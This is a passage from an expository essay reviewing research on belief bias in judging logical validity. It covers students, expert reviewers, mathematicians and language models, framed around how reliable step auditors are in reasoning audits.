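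Heit and Rotello scored the answers with a signal detection model. According to Crane, the augmented instructions moved the threshold for calling an argument valid but left people no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. A hypothetical judge shows how easily this shift could be mistaken for a cure for belief bias. The judge has a d′ of 1 throughout, with a threshold of −0.6 for believable conclusions and +0.6 for unbelievable ones.

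| Threshold | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any instruction | 86% | 46% | 54% | 14% |
| Stricter by 0.5 for every conclusion | 73% | 27% | 34% | 5% |
| Neutral (0) for every conclusion | 69% | 69% | 31% | 31% |

When the judge becomes stricter about everything, the instruction can appear to have worked even though the judge is still right on fewer than half of the conflict items. Acceptance of invalid but believable arguments falls from 54 to 34 percent, and the effect of belief on invalid arguments shrinks from 40 points to 29. But the judge now rejects nearly three quarters of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

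The bottom row shows the result a supervisor would want from an instruction to ignore belief. Accuracy on conflict items rises from 46 to 69 percent, but accuracy on the other items falls from 86 to 69 percent. Overall accuracy rises only three points because d′ is unchanged. An experiment that reported only the conflict items would show a 23-point gain, which readers might mistake for better reasoning.

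Crane gave the same two sets of instructions to 96 people, half of them students at Lancaster and half recruited online. Each judged 16 syllogisms and rated their confidence. She excluded 11 people who had rushed or given the same answer every time. The augmented wording did not change accuracy, the threshold or the time people took. It only made people less confident, which she attributed to confusion. However, each person saw only four arguments of each type, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

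Averages might also hide a benefit to some people. Crane describes a 2007 study in which Macpherson and Stanovich encouraged people to rely less on their prior beliefs. Accuracy on conflict syllogisms improved mostly among the quarter of participants with the lowest cognitive ability and changed little among the others. Trippas cites an experiment with the opposite pattern, in which strong instructions removed the bias only in people of higher ability. That experiment used if-then statements about causes. The bias is smaller to begin with in that task, which he thinks is probably why it was easier to remove.

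Each result could hold for its own task. People who can already test a simple if-then argument may only need to be told to do so, while people who had not realised that their beliefs were irrelevant may gain from any reminder. But Macpherson and Stanovich counted correct answers, so the gain they found could be a change like the one in the bottom row of the table. Such a change would still be useful in an audit, where a supervisor cares about plausible answers that don't follow, but it is unlikely to turn a weak judge of inference into a good one.

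### Training and feedback

An instruction to set beliefs aside can help only someone who has another way of judging the argument. The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes people who know the right rule but fail to use it against their first impression from people who never learned it. He calls the second problem a "mindware gap". Crane thinks such a gap may explain why feedback helped so little in her earlier experiment, in which one group received feedback on their answers over five sessions and another did not. The feedback affected people's threshold for calling an argument valid but did not make them better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

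Feedback did affect how confident people were. On invalid problems, people without feedback grew more confident over the sessions, and people with it grew less confident. Crane suggests that feedback taught people their strategy was failing without teaching them a better one. For example, someone could keep treating a single arrangement that fits the conclusion as proof of validity, while becoming less sure of their answers. Linden Ball reported in 2013 that both feedback and practice improved performance, but without a signal detection analysis it is unclear whether people's reasoning had changed or their threshold for accepting a conclusion.

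Teaching people a method should help more. In 2009, Prowse-Turner and Thompson trained people to represent syllogisms as Venn diagrams, and the trained people less often mistook a possible conclusion for a necessary one. The diagram for the police-dog problem has three overlapping circles, for highly trained dogs, police dogs and vicious dogs. "No highly trained dogs are vicious" means that the overlap of the trained and vicious circles is empty, so it is shaded. "Some police dogs are vicious" means that a cross goes where the police and vicious circles overlap. The cross has to go outside the trained circle because the rest of that overlap is shaded.

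In the diagram, "Some police dogs are not highly trained" follows because there is a cross inside the police circle and outside the trained one. "Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs" would need a cross inside the trained circle and outside the police one, and there is none, so it doesn't follow. The person never has to think about real dogs. Crane therefore considered diagrams a promising remedy for belief bias, but the 2009 study measured logical skill and didn't vary how believable the conclusions were. A person who can draw the diagram may still not bother when the conclusion is obviously true.

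After Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens taught students logic in the matching experiments described earlier, the students also became much better at rejecting invalid arguments with matching parts. This improvement, too, was in something other than belief bias, and the researchers tested the students on the same form they had learned to recognise. An auditor could presumably learn to spot a known fault in the same way, if the supervisor knew which faults to expect.

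*Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* reports two studies that measured belief bias after training in the law of large numbers, the principle that larger samples give more reliable estimates. Participants then evaluated everyday arguments whose conclusions agreed with their beliefs, conflicted with them or did neither. Belief bias disappeared when they justified their view of an argument's strength in writing, but remained when they rated the arguments on a scale.

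These were arguments from evidence, which are closer than syllogisms to the steps in a real analysis, so the split between the two formats is more worrying. Auditors often give both a written reason and a score. Trained auditors might write reasons that cite sample sizes and leave out their opinions, but still give scores that lean towards the answers they believe. The 1983 recordings are consistent with this, since students who cited both premises accepted invalid but believable arguments almost as often as the other students did. Alternatively, writing may itself make people apply what they have learned, in which case auditors should write the reason before giving the verdict. The results fit both explanations, which call for different remedies.

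### Why able reasoners are not immune

People who score well on intelligence tests judge syllogisms more accurately, but they may not be less prone to belief bias. In Crane's instruction experiment, participants with higher scores on a test of verbal and numerical ability were more accurate but as biased as the others. They also spent longer on problems with believable conclusions, but Crane found no gain in accuracy from the extra time.

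In *The SDT model of belief bias* (2013), Trippas, Handley and Verde asked whether a reasoner's ability changes the effect of belief. They started from the claim by Dube, Rotello and Heit that belief moves only the threshold. If so, belief should not affect discriminability, whatever the difficulty of the problem or the ability of the reasoner.

Trippas's thesis describes an experiment of this kind with 91 psychology students at Plymouth. Each judged 64 syllogisms, half of them valid, and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. Forty-seven students judged simple syllogisms, which require only one mental model, and the other 44 judged complex ones, which allow several. The computer paired topics with logical forms at random for each student, so that no form was tied to an easy or misleading topic. The middle terms were invented words, as in "no saws are veemers; some tools are veemers;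 so some tools are not saws", so the premises themselves were neither believable nor unbelievable.

In the published study, belief affected how well people told valid from invalid syllogisms when the syllogisms were complex, but not when they were simple. The effect also depended on ability. With unlimited time, higher-ability people were better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable than when it was believable. Lower-ability people did about equally well with both, and belief changed only their threshold for calling an argument valid. With a ten-second limit, higher-ability people instead did worse when the conclusion was unbelievable.

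The results without a time limit fit the earlier suggestion that only stronger reasoners usually search for counterexamples. Simple problems don't require this search. A mixture of stronger and weaker reasoners could also explain why the 2018 meta-analysis found almost no effect of belief on discriminability for the average person.

For a supervisor, the abler group's results mean that ability may help least on steps with plausible answers, which most need a good auditor. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an able auditor has a d′ of 1.5 for steps with implausible answers and 1.0 for steps with plausible ones, while a weaker auditor has 0.6 for both. If their thresholds are neutral, the able auditor passes 23 percent of the invalid steps with implausible answers and 31 percent of those with plausible answers, while the weaker auditor passes 38 percent of each. The able auditor is still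 the better choice, but the advantage in d′ is 0.9 on implausible answers and only 0.4 on plausible ones. The real gap between the two kinds of step may be smaller.

Thinking style, the habit of reflecting on a problem instead of going with a first answer, may be the trait that matters, rather than cognitive ability. Trippas measured both in three further experiments and concluded that ability was linked to the effect of belief on reasoning through style. On this view, abler people show the pattern because they tend to think more, and an able person who isn't inclined to check their answer has no advantage.

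Crane found some support for this. She gave participants a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, which is meant to measure how willing people are to consider other possibilities. Among the students tested in the laboratory, those with higher scores were better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable, but not when it was believable. So even the students who said they were willing to consider alternatives seem to have done so only when the conclusion looked wrong. The online participants did not show this pattern, though, and Crane tested several personality and ability measures at once, so it may be a chance result.

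*Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* (2020) shows how much people can differ across age groups. Ding, Chen and colleagues gave 24 syllogisms to 45 people aged 60 to 78 and 48 people aged 18 to 25.

| Group in Ding and colleagues | Correct when belief and logic agree | Correct when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 96% | 22% |
| Young adults | 87% | 83% |

The older group came close to judging by belief alone, and scored higher than the young on the items where belief gives the right answer. If each group was equally accurate on valid and invalid arguments, d′ would be about 1.0 for the older adults and 2.1 for the young, and the threshold for believable conclusions would be about −1.3 for the older adults and close to 0 for the young. The older adults were therefore weaker at the logic as well as more swayed by belief. These values are only a rough guide, because valid and invalid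 arguments weren't in fact equally easy.

The young adults' near-absence of bias is also unusual. Everyone had to get the practice problems right before starting, which may have ensured that they understood the task, but so did the older group. Ding and colleagues found that part of the age difference was associated with working memory and with "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy thinking. Need for cognition was related to performance on both kinds of item, and working memory only to performance on the conflict items. Education also accounted for some of the difference. A comparison at a single point in time can't show which of these causes the bias, and people who went to school forty years apart differ in many other ways.

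### What a short bias scale can tell a supervisor

If auditors differ this much, a supervisor might want to test them for belief bias before hiring, and short scales exist for this. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Berthet (2021) gave students eight syllogisms in four pairs. Each pair had one conflict item, in which validity and plausibility disagreed, and one item in which they agreed. A pair counted as biased if the student got only the conflict item wrong, so scores ran from 0 to 4. The 157 students whose answers he analysed averaged 1.5, and none scored 4.

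An average of 1.5 is hard to interpret because someone who guesses has a one in four chance of producing the biased combination on each pair and will average 1. A low score isn't proof of good reasoning either. The two arguments in a pair are either both valid or both invalid, so a student who calls every argument valid gets both right in some pairs and both wrong in the others, and still scores a perfect 0.

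The scores were also unreliable. Researchers often check a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. Berthet took his items from a belief-bias scale for which earlier researchers had reported an alpha above 0.70, but he got −0.15. Students who showed the bias on one pair were no more likely to show it on another. Similarly, success on one conflict item in 1983 barely predicted success on the next. Berthet thought belief bias was less prominent than the other biases he was studying, so he did not try to improve the scale.

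Tests of thinking style have a different weakness because participants may already know the answers. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Crane's online participants averaged 2.35 out of 3 and her laboratory students 1.33, although the two groups did equally well on the intelligence test. She suspected that some of the online group had cheated or had seen the puzzles before.

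A supervisor would learn more by testing the auditor on steps like those the auditor will face, with known verdicts and plenty of conflict items. If an auditor's true error rate on plausible but invalid steps is 50 percent, an estimate from four such steps has a standard error of 25 percentage points. With 16 steps, the number of each type that each student judged in Trippas's experiment, the standard error is 12.5 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 100 steps.

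## Experts judging methods and proofs apart from their results

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students judging short arguments. A supervisor who needs a real analysis audited would more likely choose a professional in the field. Professionals already do similar work when they review papers for journals or check proofs, which requires judging how someone reached a result as well as the result itself. Several researchers have tested how well professionals judge methods separately from results by giving them the same methods with different results.

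Some of these experiments found that experts gave lower ratings to work whose results they disliked, and some found that experts reported more errors in it. Neither finding shows that experts misjudge validity, so ratings and lists of errors matter to a step audit only if they predict wrong verdicts on validity.

### One manuscript with different results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a short manuscript to 75 people who had reviewed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a leading behaviourist journal. Some psychologists had recently argued that rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, and behaviourists strongly disagreed. The manuscript described an invented experiment on this question, in which some preschool children earned toys for solving puzzles, others had the same puzzles without rewards, and the experimenters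 later measured how much each group still used the puzzles.

Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. One group then saw results that supported the behaviourists. Another saw the same graph and tables with the labels of the rewarded and unrewarded children swapped. A third group saw no results and was told that the editor would evaluate them separately. The remaining reviewers saw ambiguous results, followed by a discussion that either sided with the behaviourists or argued against them.

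Reviewers rated the methods as poor, marginal, adequate or good, and recommended rejection, major revisions, minor revisions or acceptance. Mahoney scored both scales 0, 2, 4 or 6. The manuscript also contained an accidental error. Its methods section described eight children divided equally into three groups, which is impossible, and its results tables showed 12. The table covers the 67 reviewers who replied.

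| Version of the manuscript | Reviewers | Methods rating | Recommendation | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Unfavourable results | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers who saw favourable results rated the identical methods 1.8 points higher than those who saw unfavourable results, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect is large but very uncertain, since the reported test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval from barely above zero to about 3.5 points. (The intervals printed in the paper are wrong because they are centred on the test statistic instead of the difference in ratings.) The rating from reviewers who saw no results fell between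 the other two, so belief may have raised one rating, lowered the other, or both.

Each reviewer's separate ratings also seem to have reflected a single opinion. Among reviewers who saw clear results, the methods rating and the final recommendation correlated at 0.94, which Mahoney suggested could be a halo effect. A supervisor who asks an auditor to score several aspects of a step may therefore get the same judgment several times. Reviewers also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they expected their agreement about the methods to be 0.69, but it was 0.03.

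The accidental error is closer to what an auditor has to find. Ten of the 14 reviewers who saw unfavourable results noticed it, compared with 3 of the 12 who saw favourable ones. The difference only just reaches statistical significance. In the two groups with ambiguous results, the pattern reversed, and more reviewers noticed the error when the discussion agreed with their views. That reversal could easily be due to chance, but so could part of the main result.

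The ambiguous versions come closest to testing whether reviewers can check that a conclusion follows from the evidence, although researchers usually cite the experiment for its other groups. Both groups of reviewers read the same kind of unclear evidence, but with discussions that drew opposite conclusions, neither of which followed from it. Belief bias should have made the behaviourist reviewers more willing to accept the conclusion they favoured. On the same scale of 0 to 6, they rated the favourable discussion 1.3 and the unfavourable one 0.9, a small difference that was not significant. Reviewers criticised both versions for claiming more than the data showed, and one who read the unfavourable discussion called its conclusions "completely unsupported by their own findings".

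This is mildly encouraging for audits, but the test was weak. With so few reviewers, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of about one standard deviation or more, and scores this near the bottom of the scale leave little room for a difference. The evidence was also visibly ambiguous. On a harder step, reviewers might have missed the gap between the data and the conclusion and relied more on their beliefs.

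### What a count of errors measures

In 2008 and 2009, researchers ran a larger experiment with reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. They fabricated a well-designed randomised trial, planted errors in it, and wrote two versions, one reporting a positive result on the main outcome and the other reporting no difference. They sent the manuscript to 238 reviewers, and 210 returned reviews.

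| Measure | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.41 | 0.85 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The difference in recommendations is the least relevant to an audit, because a journal can reasonably prefer a treatment that works to one that makes no difference. Even the methods scores could differ for a good reason. When a trial finds no difference, reviewers can ask whether it had enough patients to detect one, which matters less when the trial has found an effect. The difference in finding the planted errors is harder to justify, because the errors were the same in both versions.

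This manipulation differs from the one in belief-bias experiments. A positive result is not necessarily more plausible than a null result, and the reviewers may have had no opinion about the treatment. They may have been responding to how useful or publishable the result seemed. Reviewers may also overlook errors for reasons unrelated to the result. In *Scientists' Evaluations of Research*, medical school faculty and research psychologists read brief descriptions of flawed studies that were identical except for the importance of the topic (heart disease versus heartburn, for example). They were more likely to overlook the flaws, and more lenient about publication, when the topic was important.

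Every manuscript in all three experiments had flaws, so it is impossible to tell whether reviewers were better at finding errors in some versions or only had a lower threshold, complaining about passages that seemed less suspicious. Either ability or threshold could also explain the differences in how students judge syllogisms.

In Mahoney's experiment, 25 percent of reviewers noticed an error when the results were favourable and 71 percent when they were unfavourable. A drop of about 1.2 standard deviations in the threshold for complaining could explain this difference without any change in ability. If the reviewers' ability to tell faulty passages from sound ones corresponded to a d′ of 1, they would complain about roughly 5 percent of sound passages when the results were favourable and 33 percent when they were unfavourable. An experimenter could test this by including some passages without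 errors and counting the false complaints.

When a reviewer is more lenient towards welcome results, a supervisor learns less from hearing no complaint if the result was welcome. If 10 percent of passages are faulty, the chance that an uncriticised passage is faulty is 8 percent after a favourable result and between 4 and 5 percent after an unfavourable one. Leniency alone would produce this difference, even if the reviewer could tell faulty passages from sound ones equally well in both cases.

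Reviewers can also notice an error without reporting it. A reviewer who has decided to recommend publication may consider a small mistake unimportant, while one who recommends rejection has a reason to list every fault. The number of errors in a review therefore depends partly on the recommendation the reviewer is trying to justify. A step audit reduces this problem by asking the auditor to judge a single inference, but an auditor who likes the answer could still dismiss a gap as a minor omission.

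### Scientists with opposite beliefs

Mahoney's reviewers probably shared one view of rewards, and a behaviourist might reply that a surprising result deserves extra scrutiny. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, included people on both sides of a dispute. In both a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and a survey of practising scientists, people rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. In the student experiment, the size of this effect depended on how strong the beliefs were.

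*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post, describes the design of the survey, which concerned extrasensory perception. Koehler sent a report of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 74 parapsychologists (38 percent) and 39 sceptics (30 percent) replied. The report had either good or bad methods and either a positive or a negative result, though some parapsychologists received versions without results. The good and bad methods differed in details such as how the experimenters chose targets at random, how they separated the sender from the receiver, and whether the judges knew the correct answers.

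Both groups gave higher ratings to studies whose results they agreed with. This tendency was slightly stronger among the sceptics, though the difference did not reach the usual level of significance. Since the methods were the same, the two groups cannot both have been rating the methods alone. A scientist who is nearly certain that telepathy does not exist may reasonably suspect that a positive study has a fault its report does not describe, but that suspicion should not affect a rating of the methods the report does describe.

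Koehler varied the quality of the methods as well as the result, so the experiment also showed whether the experts could tell good work from bad. Most of their written comments were negative, and the good study did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the bad one. Parapsychologists were about equally critical of both, while sceptics were less critical of the good study. However, the sceptics' ratings followed their beliefs at least as much as the parapsychologists' ratings did.

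The study of training in the law of large numbers found a similar gap between writing and scores, but the telepathy survey is too small to establish the pattern. It received about 113 replies across ten combinations of group and version, or around 11 people per combination, and those who replied may have had the strongest opinions.

Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010), in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, used a much larger sample, asking 711 psychologists to evaluate a short abstract of a study that tried to predict 40 kinds of behaviour, such as drinking alcohol or sharing money. The predictions came either from horoscopes or from the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The researchers also varied the quality of the methods, at three levels, and whether the predictions succeeded. Each psychologist rated one of the 12 resulting versions on eight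 scales, which the researchers combined into measures of quality and appropriateness.

The psychologists tended to give higher quality ratings to results that fitted their expectations, which in this experiment meant results showing that astrology failed. The abstract reported significant predictions for 15 of the 40 behaviours in the version where astrology succeeded, and for two in the version where it failed, which is the number expected by chance at the usual 5 percent level. Each conclusion matches its count, so an evaluator who took the counts as given should have accepted both conclusions.

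The low-quality abstracts have another problem. They describe only 27 participants, so a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant. The successful astrology version lists seven correlations as significant, ranging from 0.23 to 0.41, but at least five are too small. The unsuccessful version makes the same mistake with its two correlations, but correcting them leaves its conclusion intact. A careful reader therefore had good reason to mark down the abstract that favoured astrology, whatever they believed. Probably few readers did this arithmetic, but the error shows how easily two supposedly matched versions can differ in the quality of their inference.

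These experiments are strong evidence that results influence experts' ratings of methods, because the effect appears in different fields and in groups with opposite beliefs. They are weaker evidence about auditors, who judge whether an answer follows from its child answers, because that question often has an agreed answer. There is no agreed answer to how good a study's methods are, so an expert can let belief decide the rating without making an identifiable mistake.

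### Smaller effects outside the early experiments

Early estimates of reviewers' preference for positive results may also be too large. In a field experiment described in Discover magazine, the psychologists Elson, Huff and Utz gave dummy submissions to the reviewers of a real conference. They preregistered the study, committing to the design and analysis before collecting the data. The reviewers preferred significant results, but by less than in most earlier experiments, including a 1982 study at a psychology journal and a 2010 study at a medical journal. Small experiments that find a dramatic bias are easier to publish than small ones that find nothing, so the same preference may have inflated the published estimates.

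*Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real reports of controlled trials submitted for publication and found a difference in the same direction. After adjustment for study quality and other features, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results as for negative ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96). The difference was not significant, but the interval includes odds nearly twice as high for positive results. The comparison is also less direct than an experiment, because positive and negative studies can differ in ways the adjustment misses. These figures are therefore compatible with a moderate bias at journals, but the size of the effect in the 1977 experiment is a poor guide to what an auditor would do.

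### Mathematicians and flawed proofs of true theorems

Experience as a scientist does not guarantee skill at judging inferences. Mahoney cites his own earlier survey, in which over half of a national sample of scientists did not recognise that modus tollens is valid ("if the theory is right, the metal will expand; it did not expand; so the theory is wrong"). In another study, he compared 30 scientists with 15 Protestant ministers who had relatively little education. Where the groups differed, the ministers usually did better, and they used this disconfirming logic almost twice as often.

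Mathematicians are more promising as auditors, because checking whether one statement follows from others is part of their daily work. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, explains that for each new line of a proof, the reader must identify the earlier statements it relies on, then the general principle that leads from them to the new line. Mathematics educators call this principle a warrant. Authors often leave it out, so the reader has to supply it and decide whether it is acceptable. An auditor who rejects the unstated premise "rivers that cross more countries are longer" is checking a warrant.

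Weber watched eight mathematics professors judge four arguments for the statement that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. One argument was a valid proof and the other three contained serious logical errors. The professors knew the arguments were supposed to be the work of students on an introductory proof course. The three flawed arguments were conflict items because the statement they argued for is true.

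A simple example, not one of his, shows what such an error can look like. Someone wants to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. They start with an n that is divisible by 3, write it as 3k, and show that its square, 9k², is also divisible by 3. Every line is true, and so is the theorem, but the argument proves the converse. A reader who is already sure of the theorem may not notice the reversal.

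The mathematicians correctly determined which of the four arguments were valid. In an earlier study by Annie and John Selden, eight undergraduates judging the same arguments initially did no better than chance. This is the clearest evidence here that expertise can protect against the influence of a believable conclusion, but the task differed from peer review in ways that helped the mathematicians. They only had to decide whether each argument was a valid proof, and everything they needed was on the page. Because they could finish the check instead of estimating how good the work was, they had little need to rely on what they already believed.

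However, this evidence comes from only eight people, and the material was far below their level. They were also thinking aloud in front of a researcher, and they may have been on guard because they believed students had written the arguments. Weber then gave them harder arguments, supposedly written by mathematicians for a journal, one of which he had deliberately made invalid. Six of the professors had needed less than ten minutes for all four student arguments, but five professors got through only two of the harder ones in the 45 minutes available. Thoroughly checking one step at a realistic level can therefore take an expert a long time, and a supervisor who allows less time may get a verdict based on an impression.

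Even mathematicians used informal reasoning and examples as well as formal deduction. Trying numbers is a good way to expose a false warrant, since one counterexample refutes it. But when every example works, the reader has only found that the warrant is plausible, and accepting it on that basis means judging the proof partly by plausibility.

Less experienced judges often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Weber reports that he and Lara Alcock asked 13 undergraduate mathematics students to assess a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of those gave a legitimate mathematical reason, so scoring only the verdicts would overstate how many students had found the flaw. Other research he cites found that prospective elementary teachers accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column layout and rejected valid ones written as paragraphs, which suggests that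 an argument's appearance, like its conclusion, can mislead judges.

Neither group of arguments allowed a direct test of whether knowing that a theorem is true affects how mathematicians check its proof. All four student arguments had the same true conclusion, so none had a conclusion that the mathematicians doubted. A better experiment would put the same flaw into a proof of a familiar theorem and a proof of a statement not known to be true or false, then ask separate groups of mathematicians to find it.

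Mathematics cannot supply all the laboratory conditions, because a false statement has no valid proof from true assumptions. Mathematicians who know that a statement is false can therefore keep looking for the error in a supposed proof until they find it. Step auditors cannot rely on this reasoning, because a child answer may be false, and a valid step from it can then reach a false conclusion.

### When experts disagree about what follows

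Experts can also reach different verdicts because they have different standards for a proof. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident. Those who had accepted it usually kept their verdict after hearing a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

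Everyone judged the same argument for the same conclusion, so differences in how plausible it was are an unlikely cause of the disagreement. The applied mathematicians may have allowed an author to leave more unsaid. The disagreement evidently remained after someone pointed it out, so it was not just a slip. The same could happen in an audit, where one auditor would fail a step because its warrant is missing and another would pass it because any competent reader can supply the warrant. A supervisor might wrongly conclude that belief had influenced one of them.

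Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that mathematicians strongly agreed that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about proofs using methods such as visual inference, in which a diagram supplies part of the argument, but they knew that many colleagues might not share their judgment. Despite the disagreement found in 2013, then, experts can be expected to agree on standard steps, while for unusual ones a supervisor would have to decide beforehand what counts as following.

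An argument's supposed author can also affect how it is judged. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, supposedly written by either mathematicians or undergraduates. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the stated author. This can be reasonable when a teacher is marking, because a student who omits a warrant may not know that warrant, while a professional probably does. It is a problem when the question is whether the written argument supports its conclusion.

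In three experiments, undergraduates and research mathematicians both found some arguments more persuasive when an expert mathematician's name was attached. The researchers proposed that the name matters only when the reader is already unsure of the argument. In a survey of 118 American mathematicians, 72 percent agreed that it is not uncommon for them to believe a proof is correct because an academic journal has published it.

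This is a sensible way to save time for someone who only needs to use a theorem, but for an auditor it leads to the same double counting as relying on the answer's plausibility. If a referee passes a proof because its author is reliable, and readers then trust the proof because a referee passed it, possibly no one has read it carefully.

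## Language models as judges of validity

Some of Weber's harder proofs took mathematicians more than 20 minutes each, so few supervisors could afford to pay experts to check every step of a large decomposition. Much of that checking will probably go to language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. They may have learned human belief bias from that writing.

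In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and their colleagues found that language models often accepted invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable, according to *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025). A 2024 journal article by Dasgupta and Lampinen's group reported the same tendency in syllogisms and in the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing an if-then rule. Researchers who study language models usually call this the content effect. The models of 2022 were much weaker than today's, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

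### Ten models, with and without reasoning

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten openly available models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. The models have 4 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms by combining all 64 possible pairs of premise forms with ten sets of related terms, such as "labradors, dogs, canines", and conclusions that were either true or false in the real world. They kept 30 percent for testing.

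Their measure of the content effect is the average amount by which a plausible conclusion raises the acceptance rate:

content effect = ½ × [(valid plausible − valid implausible) + (invalid plausible − invalid implausible)]

A score of 0 means plausibility makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means it determines every verdict. The students in the three 1983 experiments would have scored between 0.39 and 0.65.

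Each model judged the arguments in two ways, by replying only "valid" or "invalid" and by reasoning step by step before answering. The table shows acceptance rates for two of the models.

| Model in Bertolazzi and colleagues | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 100% | 61% | 33% | 2% | 0.348 |
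| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | 99% | 93% | 13% | 0% | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 97% | 61% | 9% | 3% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 99% | 98% | 3% | 0% | 0.017 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 0.096 and 0.014 for the two models when they reasoned first, a difference too small to matter.

When the two models gave only a verdict, Qwen2.5-32B accepted many invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, while Qwen3-14B erred mostly by rejecting valid arguments with surprising conclusions. Reasoning before the verdict nearly removed the effect of plausibility in Qwen3-14B, but Qwen2.5-32B still accepted 13 percent of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions.

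Across all ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for bare verdicts and from −0.006 to 0.147 after reasoning. Reasoning did not change the effect in the largest Qwen-3 model, where it was already small. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that models' step-by-step reasoning often had the same bias as their direct answers, with the models building a logical-looking case for whatever conclusion sounded right. That experiment cut replies off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have left some models too little room to reason.

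Like the interaction index, the content effect is a difference between percentages, so it depends on both the threshold and discriminability. Estimates that separate the two are rough here because the models made few errors. When Qwen2.5-32B gave only a verdict, its threshold was about −1.0 for plausible conclusions and +0.9 for implausible ones, a slightly larger shift than in the third 1983 experiment. Its content effect was smaller than those students' because it was much better at telling valid from invalid. When it reasoned before answering, its content effect fell by nearly three quarters, but the gap between its thresholds shrank only from about 1.9 to 1.1. Much of the improvement therefore came from getting better at telling valid from invalid, and a good part of the bias remained.

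### "Valid" and "plausible" inside the models

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these just before the model answered, averaged them separately for arguments that the model called valid and invalid, and subtracted the "invalid" average from the "valid" one. The difference is a vector that points from "invalid" to "valid" in the space of activations. They obtained a second vector, from "implausible" to "plausible", from a separate task in which the models judged whether single statements were true.

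The two vectors had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two models in the table, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They might be similar only because both point towards a positive answer, so the researchers made control vectors from two other yes-or-no style tasks, one about harmful requests and one about broader and narrower categories. The similarity of these to the validity vector was only −0.17 to 0.13.

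To test whether the plausibility vector influences validity verdicts, the researchers added it to a model's activations while the model judged validity, or subtracted it if the model was about to answer "valid". This reversed most verdicts at some of the later layers, and nearly every model had at least one layer where more than three quarters flipped. The validity vector could also flip judgments of plausibility. The experiment shows that shifting activations along the plausibility vector is enough to change a validity verdict. It is weaker evidence that ordinary content effects arise in this way, because the researchers made the shift themselves.

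Models with more similar vectors also tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect. But the vectors were about as similar when models reasoned first as when they gave bare verdicts, so this overlap can't explain why reasoning helps. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave that question open. They suspect the overlap comes from the training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises and so usually reach true conclusions.

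They then built a debiasing vector by subtracting the average activations in the plausibility task from those in the validity task. Adding 1.5 times this vector at one layer cut the content effect of bare verdicts from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. They chose the layer by its results, so these figures may slightly overstate the improvement.

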